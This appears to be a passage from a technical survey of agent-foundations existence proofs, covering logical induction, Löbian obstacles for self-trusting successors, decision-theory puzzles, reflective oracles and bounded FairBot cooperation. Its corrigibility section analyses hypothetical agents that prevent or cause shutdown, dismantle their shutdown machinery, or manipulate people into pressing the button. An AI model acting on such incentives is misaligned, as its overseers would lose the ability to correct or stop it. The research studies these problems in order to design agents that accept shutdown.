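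A logical inductor also trusts its later probabilities, with a comparable exception. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, it gives φ at least about 95% now, even if it would otherwise have thought φ unlikely. It also never expects its probabilities to move in a particular direction, since it would already have moved them. The exception involves sentences such as "on a certain later day, my probability for this sentence will be below one half". If the inductor learns that the later probability will be one half or more, the sentence is false, so it should now give the sentence a probability near 0 instead of matching the later one. The theorem handles this by replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one, so that cases close to it count only in part. This weaker form of self-trust is possible for a reasoner that uses probabilities, although Gödel, Stephen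 Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser had shown in the 1930s that strong forms are impossible for systems of formal proof.

### What holds only in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their program to meet two desiderata, computability and resistance to Dutch books, and then proved that ten others follow. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning about logic. The result is good evidence that the twelve are consistent, but weaker evidence that the criterion captures what people originally wanted. They also chose the formal versions of the ten, so Frege's worry about reinterpreted words applies. For example, the calibration theorem guarantees that about 80% of the claims given probabilities near 80% are true, but only if their frequency of truth settles down. If it keeps swinging, as it does for claims in ever larger groups, the inductor can look badly calibrated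 most of the time.

Critch's slides suggest that the result surprised people in the field. He lists self-trust, resistance to exploitation and learning that outpaces proof as more feasible than one might think, and writes that he had not expected anyone to solve the problem this way for at least a decade. This is one author's recollection, and it shows more doubt about how soon a solution would come than about whether one existed.

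Several of the twelve properties describe only the prices that the market approaches after infinitely many days, including full coherence, both forms of non-dogmatism and the comparison with Solomonoff induction. Demski's 2012 algorithm was already coherent in the limit. Even a program that gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof, and 1 afterwards, eventually gives the right probability to every provable sentence.

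The other properties, such as approximate coherence and learning from frequencies, apply sooner. If a polynomial-time program can list a series of theorems, the inductor's probability for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if proving that theorem takes until long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. But the inductor can make any finite number of mistakes first, so the criterion guarantees nothing about a particular sentence on a particular day. Someone could take a logical inductor, set every price on day 23 to zero, and still have a logical inductor. On an early day, the prices could be 12 cents for "φ and ψ" and 1 cent for ψ alone, which would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200% if the definition did not cap it at 100%.

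The program also fails some requirements. It isn't efficient, and it can't direct its effort towards the claims that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear how well it handles old evidence and questions about what would follow if a false statement were true. They say it gives "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account of how to manage logical uncertainty".

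"Logical Induction" gives no useful bound on how long a logical inductor's probabilities take to become accurate. Suppose the inductor works over a theory that can describe computer programs. Then no program can calculate, for each provable sentence, how many days the inductor will take to come within a chosen distance of certainty, because such a program could be used to decide which sentences have proofs.

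## What an existence proof leaves undecided

The proof that logical inductors exist leaves open how long they take to become accurate. Other correct existence proofs leave open more basic questions, such as whether the object that meets the requirements is of any interest, or whether the requirements are still the ones people started with.

### An agent that simulates its successor

If a predictor that always answers 0 meets a list of requirements, the list is obviously too weak. The weakness is harder to see when the requirements look demanding. Yudkowsky's example is again the agent that designs its own successor. As *Tiling agents* explains, such an agent may create similar or slightly better versions of itself, which create further versions in turn. Suppose we require the agent to build a successor only after establishing that the successor will serve the agent's goal, and we require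 that the successor be able to do the same.

With unlimited computation, exact simulation of the successor meets both requirements, but only for a limited number of generations, because each agent has to be smaller than the last. If an exact simulation needs one unit of memory more than the simulated agent has, an agent with 100 units can approve a successor with at most 99, and the line ends within 100 generations. Shrinking successors also don't fit the original aim, which was to understand agents that improve themselves.

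Yudkowsky answers the complaint by turning it into a new requirement, that the successor need not be weaker than the agent that builds it. The agent then cannot work out exactly what the successor will do, so it must approve the successor on general grounds, much as someone can trust a chess program to win without knowing its moves. He calls this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Demski and Garrabrant describe a harder version, in which the successor is more intelligent than the agent that builds it and must still be trustworthy.

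The trivial solution was useful because Yudkowsky could say what was wrong with it. He warns that when a paper on a confusing problem is very easy to write, its author has probably simplified away the confusing part. But each time a desideratum is added, the old proof doesn't show that anything satisfies the longer list.

### Löb's theorem and the successor's proofs

Logic seems to offer general grounds for trust. Suppose that each agent acts only after proving, in some theory T, that its action is safe. T includes arithmetic, so it can express claims about its own proofs. Write □P for the claim that T proves P. Löb's theorem, as *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, is that

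if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

According to Löb's theorem, a theory can prove "if P is provable in this theory, then P is true" only for statements P that it already proves.

The proof uses the diagonal lemma to get a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P, roughly "if T proves L, then P". Assume that T proves □P → P.

1. If T proves L, it also proves □L → P, because the two are equivalent. It proves □L as well, because it can check its own proofs. So it proves P. T can carry out this argument itself, and therefore proves □L → □P.
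2. Together with the assumption, this means that T proves □L → P.
3. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore □L.
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves P.

Suppose agent A₁ is thinking of building A₂, which uses the same theory T. A₁ knows that A₂ will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe. To approve A₂, A₁ must be able to infer "b is safe" from "T proves that b is safe" for every b that A₂ might choose. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if it already proves that b is safe. So A₁ would have to examine each of A₂'s possible actions in advance, which is the kind of detailed prediction that the new desideratum was meant to avoid.

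Designers cannot avoid this problem by giving T an axiom that everything T proves is true. The axiom would imply that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem T would prove 0 = 1. T would then prove every other statement too, including that the most dangerous actions are safe.

An agent can, however, trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ with the added assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve one that uses T₉₉, but after a hundred generations the line reaches T₀ and has no added assumptions left to drop. This need for successively weaker theories is the Löbian obstacle, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) traces to work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff in 2013.

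One of MIRI's reviewers pointed out that designers can start with as many layers of trust as they like. Soares agreed that this helps in a sense, but thought it missed the underlying problem, because MIRI wanted to know why its best models of reasoning could not handle self-reference and did not plan to run such agents. The reviewer also suggested letting an agent improve one component at a time, but Soares replied that MIRI had tried this and it hadn't helped. A proof that a million generations are possible might satisfy an engineer, but it doesn't show that the line can continue indefinitely.

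*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions of endless sequences of agents. In both, each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. Such constructions can have drawbacks, as with parametric polymorphism, a method Fallenstein and Soares presented at a conference in 2014.

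In outline, the theory T includes a symbol, κ, for a whole number that its axioms leave unspecified. T also includes a limited assumption that its own proofs are sound: if κ is above 0 and T proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1. The resulting theory is consistent. When κ is 0, the assumption has no effect, so everything T proves about κ is true of 0. The assumption is therefore correct when κ is 1, and by the same reasoning when κ is 2, 3 or any other whole number.

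Agents now act only after proving that an action is safe for the next κ steps. If κ is 0, A₁ has nothing to prove. Otherwise, A₁ knows that A₂ will act only after proving safety for κ steps, and it may conclude that A₂'s action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Building A₂ takes one step, which brings the total back to κ. A₂ can therefore use the same theory as A₁, and the sequence of successors can continue indefinitely.

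The agents lose the ability to prove that they are safe forever. Someone outside the system can see that κ might be any number, so the guarantee covers every finite stretch of time, but the agents cannot in general draw this conclusion. The method also works best for goals that fail at a definite moment, such as keeping a reactor cool. If the goal is to press a button eventually, every agent could leave the job to its successor without failing at any step.

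*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests a different concession: letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then needs to trust only particular conclusions the second reaches, rather than every decision it might make. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they admit self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements that avoid the problem. Löb's proof needs only self-reference and three rules about provability, so any logic that keeps self-reference but avoids Löb's theorem must give up at least one of those rules.

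### Prices that never change

Sometimes an existence proof succeeds, but a later result suggests that one of the requirements was wrong. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader with limited risk can make unlimited profits. A logical inductor's prices converge over time. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that using those final prices every day would fail the criterion, even though one would expect them to be the best prices.

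Suppose prices never change. If they are incoherent, a trader can exploit them by betting repeatedly on the same inconsistency, so suppose they are also coherent. Take an endless string of binary digits about which the theory proves nothing. The string has eight possible three-digit beginnings, exactly one of which is right, so their prices add up to $1 and at least one costs 12.5 cents or less. Likewise, at least one m-digit beginning costs no more than 2^(−m) dollars.

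Each day, a trader sells yesterday's shares and spends $1 on the next beginning in a list of all the beginnings. Prices never change, so he always gets his dollar back and never risks more than $1. On the day he buys the cheapest ten-digit beginning, he owns at least 1,024 shares, which are worth at least $1,024 in any plausible world where that beginning is right. Longer beginnings give him larger holdings, so his plausible wealth has no upper limit and he exploits the market.

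Someone who announced the final prices every day would fail the criterion, even if they got the prices from an oracle. The result therefore doesn't depend on the fact that no program could produce those prices. Such a program could be used to separate provable sentences from refutable ones, which no program can do. According to the post, the criterion is too strong because it restricts how prices approach their limit as well as what the limit is.

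The trader's wealth rises without limit on a single string, which we can find by always choosing the cheaper of the two possible next digits. Even if that string is the true one, he is down by $1 on most days and is rich on paper only on the rare days when he holds one of its beginnings. The post therefore considers two weaker definitions of exploitation. One requires the trader's wealth to grow towards infinity and stay high, not just jump occasionally. The other requires him to get rich in a set of worlds with positive total probability under some suitable measure, so a single string would not count, particularly one that no program can print.

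A commenter argued that no constant prices can satisfy the first of these weaker definitions either. The trader can look for statements such that the first n of them together cost at most 2^(−n) dollars, and spend 2^(−n) dollars on each such combination. He spends at most $1 in total and gets at least one share each time. If all the statements are true, he ends up with unlimited shares worth $1 each, and he never has to sell them. The commenter did not prove some details about continuity but expected them to be routine.

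In a later discussion, one participant recalled unpublished work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, on a relaxed criterion that does allow constant prices. Apparently, a method that meets the relaxed criterion whatever the deductive process proves also meets the original one. The original criterion's extra strictness would then exclude only prices tailored in advance to one set of theorems, which is foreknowledge rather than learning. Nobody had written up the proof by the time of that discussion, so it is uncertain how much of the original criterion is an accident of its wording. The existence proof could not have shown whether the criterion was stricter than necessary, because anything that meets a strict criterion also meets every weaker one.

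### Choosing actions with a logical inductor

An agent needs to act on its probabilities as well as hold them. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes what goes wrong when an agent gets its probabilities from a logical inductor and uses a standard rule to choose its action.

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and takes whichever has the higher expected payoff conditional on taking it. With some logical inductors, the agent settles on $5. A trader who starts with most of the money in the market can bet that the agent would get nothing if it took the $10. The bet is called off if the agent takes the $5. While he backs this bet, the market's prices make $10 look like the worse choice, so the agent takes $5, and the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet the next day. The logical induction criterion protects the market only from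 bad bets that are eventually resolved, so it doesn't rule out this one.

Agents that rely on proofs have a related weakness. When an agent choosing between $5 and $10 takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, because an implication with a false premise is true. If the agent proved this statement before choosing, it would take the $5, which would make the premise false.

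One repair is to make the agent take each action with some small probability ε, even when it would prefer not to. It then learns what the $10 is worth and takes it nearly all the time. But an agent that makes many decisions may not survive occasionally doing something terrible. Exploring also teaches the agent only what happens when it takes an action by accident, and other people may respond differently when it takes the same action deliberately.

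Garrabrant illustrates this with a bonus. In dollar terms, the agent gets the sum it takes, plus $100 times the inductor's probability that it takes the $5. An agent that reliably took $5 would get about $105, and one that reliably took $10 would get about $10. But the inductor cannot predict when the agent will explore, so at those moments the bonus is the same whichever sum the agent takes, and $10 looks better by $5. The agent learns to take the $10 and loses nearly all of the bonus. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, and some philosophers would say the agent is right to take the $10, so they would not count the result as a failure.

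The second obstacle is harder to dismiss this way. An agent takes either $5 or $10 and keeps the money. A powerful predictor can work out everything about the agent except one random bit, which the agent knows. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets $100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken $5 if the bit had been 0. The best policy is to take $5 when the bit is 0 and $10 when it is 1, which pays either $5 or about $110, for an average of about $57.50. But an agent that already knows the bit has no reason to follow this policy, because when the bit is 0 there is no bonus to win, and when it is 1 the agent can no longer affect what it would have done otherwise. So it takes $10 in both cases and averages about $10.

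Before learning the bit, the same agent would want to bind itself to the better policy, and would rewrite its own code if it could. It is therefore poorly suited to starting a line of successors that all choose the way it does. The situation is less contrived than it looks. Garrabrant compares it to poker, where a player who bets strictly according to his hand soon reveals what he holds.

Updateless decision theory handles such cases for an ordinary Bayesian, who can go back to a prior probability distribution and use it to choose a policy. A logical inductor has no such prior. Its probabilities come from a history of bets, and Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that nobody knew how to combine these probabilities with an updateless choice of policy.

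Garrabrant didn't prove that the combination is impossible. One commenter replied that agents with a halting oracle don't need random exploration, so the first obstacle may arise only in the approximation, not in the ideal. Eisenstat wrote that ideas from proof-based agents could also solve the simple choice between $5 and $10 within logical induction, although the more interesting decisions are those where the agent can't prove what each action would lead to. The two existence proofs show that each half of the agent is possible, but not whether one agent can have both.

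### An agent that lets people switch it off

Researchers still disagree about whether anything can meet the requirements that *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets for an AI with a shutdown button.

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause others to.
4. Any new agents it builds also meet these conditions.
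5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

A machine that never does anything meets the first four requirements, so the difficulty comes from requiring it to be useful. An agent that expects to score 10 if it stays on and 0 if it is off has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If its designers give it 20 for shutting down, it has a reason to press the button itself. Soares and colleagues examined several ways of scoring outcomes and found none that they could show to meet the whole list, leaving the problem "wide-open". *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* emphasizes that their results follow directly from maximizing expected utility, without exotic assumptions.

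In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed making the two incentives equal. He imagined a person ready to detonate explosives if an AI misbehaved. The AI would normally try to gain control of the detonator or the person, so he wanted to make it indifferent to the explosion. Applied to a button, his proposal gives the agent compensation when someone presses it. If the best the agent can expect is 10 from its ordinary goal and 4 from shutting down properly, the compensation is 10 − 4 = 6, and it expects 10 either way.

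According to a reference article also called *Utility indifference*, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found a flaw in this scheme. It arises because the compensation formula subtracts the shutdown score. Suppose the agent can dismantle the machinery that makes a shutdown safe, so that its best shutdown score falls from 4 to 0. The compensation rises from 6 to 10, so the agent still expects 10. It has no reason to keep the machinery and would dismantle it to save a penny.

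The scheme can also reward the agent for causing a shutdown. Suppose its ordinary goal will turn out to be worth 10 or 2, with equal probability, and the designers set the compensation for shutdown to the goal's average value in cases where nobody presses the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 6. If it arranges for someone to press the button whenever it learns that the goal will be worth 2, the remaining unpressed cases are all worth 10, so the compensation is also 10 and the agent gets 10 in every case. Designers can correct this second fault by calculating the compensation differently, but the correction gives the agent no reason to preserve its shutdown machinery.

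Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets aside successor agents and asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that suggest why this is hard. Simple arithmetic illustrates the first for an expected-utility maximizer. Suppose someone will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if the agent interferes to prevent the pressing, and 0.9 if it interferes to cause it. If staying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 7, interfering to prevent the pressing 9.4, and interfering to cause it 4.6, so the agent interferes to prevent it. If shutting down were worth more than staying on, the agent would interfere to cause the pressing. It leaves the button alone only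 if it is exactly indifferent between staying on and shutting down.

The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will seldom be indifferent. An agent that regards staying on and shutting down as equal will prefer to stay on if doing so brings one more coin, provided that it can tell a larger reward from a smaller one. The third theorem concerns patience. According to an earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem*, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the button. Suppose that staying on brings one extra point at every step. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the extra points are worth 10 today, and the agent would not give up 20 points to stay on. If each step counts for 99% as much, they are worth 100, and the agent would give up the 20.

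*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes these results as a proof that no agent can be both useful and willing to shut down. Thornley claims only that agents that satisfy certain conditions will often interfere with the shutdown button. An agent that violates one of those conditions may still be both useful and willing to shut down.

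*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) questions one of the six conditions behind the first theorem, that the agent cares only about the consequences of interfering with the button and not about the interference itself. Thorstad's dog wants to keep a piece of rubbish in its mouth, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to stay on until someone asks it to stop. An agent that meets the condition may also change its beliefs when asked to stop, since an urgent warning is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous.

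Thorstad, however, considers a shorter list of requirements. He asks only that agents accept shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and he does not object to agents that encourage people to switch them off. His reply also depends on agents caring about human wishes, but designers want a shutdown button in large part because agents might not care. He thinks people who expect agents not to care should have to defend that assumption.

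### Giving up a condition

Later proposals mostly remove a requirement or one of the assumptions about preferences. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) drops the ban on causing shutdown and describes an AI whose final goal is to be shut down, so that if it escaped human control it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an AI might manipulate people into pressing the button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* considers this problem less serious than it sounds.

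Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose 2026 work Thorstad describes, drop the assumption that an agent can rank any two outcomes. They train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length and to choose at random between lengths. In small grid worlds, their agents collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length while showing almost no preference about how long they last. This result is experimental evidence, not a proof, and it depends on a definition of usefulness that compares an agent only with others that last as long.

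Suppose an agent can live for two steps and collect one coin, or press a button to live for five steps and collect 99. An agent that chooses between the two lengths with equal probability averages 50 coins but counts as perfectly useful. Thorstad objects that the loss grows without limit as the larger prize grows. With only two lengths, the agent always averages at least half the larger prize, but with more lengths it can lose a larger share. Whether these agents meet Thornley's third condition depends on what "competent" means.

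Benavoli and colleagues claim to solve the shutdown problem by giving shutdown instructions absolute priority. If ignoring an instruction carries a penalty of 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 can outweigh it. They therefore drop the Archimedean property, under which enough of a smaller good outweighs a larger one, and rank outcomes first by obedience and only then by success at the task. They also assume that whether a human prefers shutdown depends on the instruction she gives, and admit that this is hard to learn from preference data. *The Law of Stop* (2026) adds the condition that the surrounding systems can cope when the AI stops.

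Absolute priority has its own drawback when the agent is uncertain. The agent would accept any loss at the task to reduce the chance of disobedience by one in a billion, so the task would affect its choice only between actions that were exactly equally safe. And if the top level scores only obedience to instructions that people have already given, the agent may still gain by preventing them from giving new ones. A solution needs a top-level score that also accounts for this interference, without making the agent useless.

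*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to meet four of the 2015 desiderata, using an extension of its method for the one about successors. The method can start from any goal, unlike the off-switch game, a 2017 model in which an AI accepts shutdown because it is trying to serve a human and is unsure what she wants. An AI that is not already trying to serve her has no such incentive to accept shutdown.

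Always deferring to a human is not always best, even for an AI that shares her goal. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a human wants to run some code to delete files. Only she knows whether her computer has the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Old-system code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, new-system code has a payoff of 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, and doing nothing has a payoff of 0. If the AI always asks before running the code, the human learns nothing about it, so she agrees only when she has the new system, and the average payoff is 1. If the AI runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, she can infer the code's type from being asked, and the average payoff is 1.75.

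### Nayebi's proof

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) adapts this game and claims to meet all five of the 2015 desiderata. The assistant gets separate scores for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. These scores are weighted in that order, from highest to lowest, with gaps large enough that success at the task never outweighs a breach of safety.

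In the one-round version, the assistant can act, wait for the human's decision or switch itself off. Waiting earns +1 on the most important score and either alternative earns −1, so every optimal assistant waits. The human then decides whether it acts. This proof is close to a trivial solution, because the scoring rewards almost exactly the behavior that the theorem guarantees. The assistant can still be useful, though. Nayebi's assistant can send truthful messages, and in the file example it could tell the human which code it has. She would then allow only code that suits her system, and the average would rise to 2, which is better than acting without asking. But the assistant has to ask about everything, and the scoring includes no penalty for taking up her time.

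The multi-round version covers the remaining desideratum, about new agents, by stipulating that every agent the assistant creates inherits the assistant's scores. The rules of the game also end play whenever either side chooses to switch off. Nayebi also proves that no single reward can secure all five desiderata in every environment of a class that includes environments where an agent can overwrite its own rewards. The assistant in this game also maximizes a single number, the weighted total of its scores, but fixed formulas define those scores and no action can overwrite them, so the positive theorem holds in a more favorable setting.

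A stricter limitation comes from the size of the safety margins. Let γ be the weight the assistant gives to a reward one round later, compared with the same reward now, and let α be the weight on avoiding irreversible effects. The theorem requires a margin that is smaller than α to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes all four safety weights. None of those weights is smaller than α, so the total is more than 4α. Therefore

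α > 8αγ/(1 − γ), which means γ < 1/9.

The theorem covers only assistants that value a reward in the next round less than a ninth as much as one now, and a reward in the round after that at most about 1% as much. Enlarging the gaps between the weights when γ is close to 1, as Nayebi suggests, does not help, because the weights appear on both sides of the inequality and the limit of 1/9 holds for any choice of them. The proof therefore does not cover patient agents, and Thornley argues that patience makes agents willing to give up a lot to control the button.

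The bound on failures also weakens quickly as the game gets longer. The theorem multiplies the assistant's errors by a factor that, for γ below 1/9, exceeds 400 million after ten rounds. Its guarantee that the human will benefit is even narrower, because it requires the expected task score to be at least the maximum possible score in every safe round. The two must therefore be equal, and the formula then allows no error. The one-round theorem avoids both problems, but an assistant that makes only one decision has no later rounds to protect by keeping people away from the switch.

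## From existence proofs to agents with limited computation

If proofs about ideal agents help people who study agents with limited computation, later work should show it. A proof can help by showing researchers which condition to relax, by supplying an argument that they reuse in a proof about more limited agents, or by leading to code that someone ran. Five lines of work are connected clearly enough to earlier results about ideal agents to check for such help. Because they were chosen for their visible connections, they can show that such help occurs, but not how often proofs about ideal agents fail to help.

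### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked whether rational players who don't know each other's strategies will learn to play a Nash equilibrium. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) describe Kalai and Lehrer's answer in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The players repeat the same game forever. Each starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it after every round, and plays a best response to its current beliefs. If every prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, play eventually gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

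The condition is hard to meet because players' strategies are best responses to their beliefs about each other's strategies. A suitable set of strategies must therefore contain the best responses to beliefs about that same set. A set containing only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium qualifies, but it leaves the players nothing to learn. The set of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member positive probability.

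Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example of a set of strategies that contains a best response whatever the player's prior. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a chosen day, which may never come, or until either player defects, and then defects forever. Suppose a player expects the other to cooperate today and to defect tomorrow with probability q. Defecting now pays 3 today and 1 tomorrow. Cooperating today and defecting tomorrow pays 2 today and an average of 3 − 2q tomorrow, so waiting is better than defecting now if q is below one half. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the example fails if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's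 last move, because the best responses then fall outside the set.

John Nachbar proved that, for many repeated games, no set of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

1. The players learn to predict each other's actions.
2. Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another strategy in the set.
3. Every randomizing strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart there, which only takes actions that the randomizing strategy takes with more than some fixed probability.
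4. Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

Matching Pennies illustrates the source of the problem. Two deterministic players cannot both learn to predict each other, because each could then win every round, and a round has only one winner.

Leike and his co-authors considered the set of all strategies that programs can carry out with access to one fixed reflective oracle, the randomizing device that answers questions about programs that consult it. A Bayesian player predicts by averaging over all these programs. Another program with the same oracle can compute this average, because the oracle fills in the missing probability for programs that never answer. As in one-round games, the player needs only one call to the oracle to find the better of two actions, so its best response is also in the set. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016),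 concludes that such a player has a grain of truth even when its environment contains Bayesian players as powerful as itself.

Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to the set because the set violates the condition about deterministic counterparts. We can number the programs that may consult the oracle and define a strategy that, on day t, queries the oracle about whether program t is more likely than not to choose action 1, then does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the set has a number, and on the day with that number the new strategy is certain to act differently. The new strategy therefore has no deterministic counterpart. This is the diagonal argument again, and as with the perfect predictor, the solution is to let the answers be random.

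Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection, in which they added small random amounts to the payoffs so that two actions almost never have exactly the same value. Rational players then have no reason to randomize, and in Matching Pennies they either fail to predict each other or fail to use their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that this argument needs payoffs drawn from a continuous range, whereas their set is countable. The oracle is also free in how it treats programs that never answer, which is enough to make the values of two actions exactly equal.

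### An oracle that a program can approach

The original proof gave no method for finding a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues showed that at least one is limit-computable, by building it in stages. They number all the questions one can ask the oracle. At stage k, their algorithm picks answers to the first k questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k), and runs the machines in those questions for k steps. It leaves open whatever depends on later questions, unfinished runs or rounding errors. Then it checks for contradictions. For example, if a machine already returns 1 with probability above p, the answer to whether that probability exceeds p must be 1. When the algorithm can't extend its answers to the next stage, it goes back and tries others.

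The liar machine returns the opposite of the oracle's answer about it at p = 1/2. When the algorithm works in eighths, rounding can hide an error of up to 1/16. If the oracle answers 1 with probability 5/8, the liar returns 0 with probability at least 9/16, which is above one half. The oracle should then have answered 0 every time, so the algorithm rejects 5/8. If the oracle answers 1 with probability 1/2, the check shows only that the liar returns each output with probability at least 7/16. This is consistent with the oracle's answer, so the algorithm accepts 1/2, and it rejects every other multiple of 1/8.

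The search never runs out of candidates, because any reflective oracle passes every check once its answers are rounded. This step relies on the 2015 theorem that a reflective oracle exists. There are finitely many choices at each stage, so the algorithm revises its choice at each stage only finitely often, and its answers converge. Leike and his co-authors could probably have proved the step by finding suitable answers for each finite stage separately, but that would have needed a fixed-point argument much like those in the 2015 paper.

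A limit-computable oracle cannot also serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a program could use the halting answers to work out the oracle's answer about that program, and then do the opposite.

### Known and unknown games

In 2016, Leike and his co-authors wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies immediately to their set of strategies. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove this. They fix the problem with a single strategy, ζ, that represents a player's uncertainty about an opponent. For any strategy in the set, ζ gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction, such as 1/100, of the probability that strategy gives it. The fraction depends on the strategy but does not shrink as the game goes on, so enough evidence can always overcome a poor starting guess. If the players know the game and model each opponent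 by ζ, their play comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. This is surprising in Matching Pennies, where equilibrium play is random, because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response.

Players who don't know which game they are in may never reach equilibrium, even if their priors contain a grain of truth. Suppose one player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The first player wins two rounds in three and could win them all by always choosing heads. But its prior may give a high probability to a world in which any departure from the pattern leads to zero reward forever. It then never departs from the pattern, so it never learns that there is no such penalty. A similar prior can keep the other player from changing its strategy.

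Thompson sampling avoids this problem. Each player draws a hypothesis about its environment at random, weighted by current probability, and acts as if that hypothesis were true for long enough to cover most of the future that the player cares about. It then draws again. If each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, for example, the next 459 steps contain 99% of the total value. With this method, the probability that each player is within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1 in every computable game. The players need not know at the start that there are other players. They may remain wrong about situations that never come up.

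The players must also share an oracle. If two drivers consulted different oracles, one might be told that everyone drives on the left and the other that everyone drives on the right. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify this assumption for people, though they speculate that it might fit people who share a culture.

Reflective oracles provided the set of strategies, showed that randomness was the way to avoid the impossibility result in Nachbar's theorem, and supplied a step in the proof of limit-computability. Wyeth and colleagues note that the first non-trivial set took 22 years to find, and it came out of the research on reflective oracles. They leave open how special these oracles are among possible solutions, so there may be a solution without them. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", but hope it can lead to practical methods.

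### Cooperation between programs with limited proof search

A more direct move from unlimited to limited agents began with programs that read each other's source code before playing a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so adding a comment to one of two copies makes both defect. Ten years later, Mihály Bárász, Christiano, Yudkowsky and others described agents that cooperate more flexibly by proving things about each other. Those agents search through proofs of every length, so no computer could run them. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) asked whether programs with a limit on proof length could do the same.

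His main example is FairBot, a program that searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects.

If k is large enough, two FairBots each find a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. This is surprising because each waits for such a proof before cooperating, which seems to lead both to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and all of them gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports a similar result from talks to about 100 computer science students and faculty, of whom around 95% expected defection.

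With unlimited search, this follows from Löb's theorem, by which any theory that proves "a proof of P would make P true" also proves P. Here P is the statement that the FairBots cooperate. But the ordinary theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof of P, so a FairBot that only checks proofs of up to k characters might not find it.

Critch's version covers a family of statements p(k), such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose a theory proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f(k) grows fast enough, the theory proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. When proofs are easy to check, f(k) only needs to grow faster than the number of digits in k.

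The proof uses a sentence ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". The function g grows faster than the number of digits in k but more slowly than f.

1. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof that short. Together with a proof that this proof exists, it yields a proof of p(k), and for large k the result still fits within f(k) characters. By assumption, p(k) is then true.
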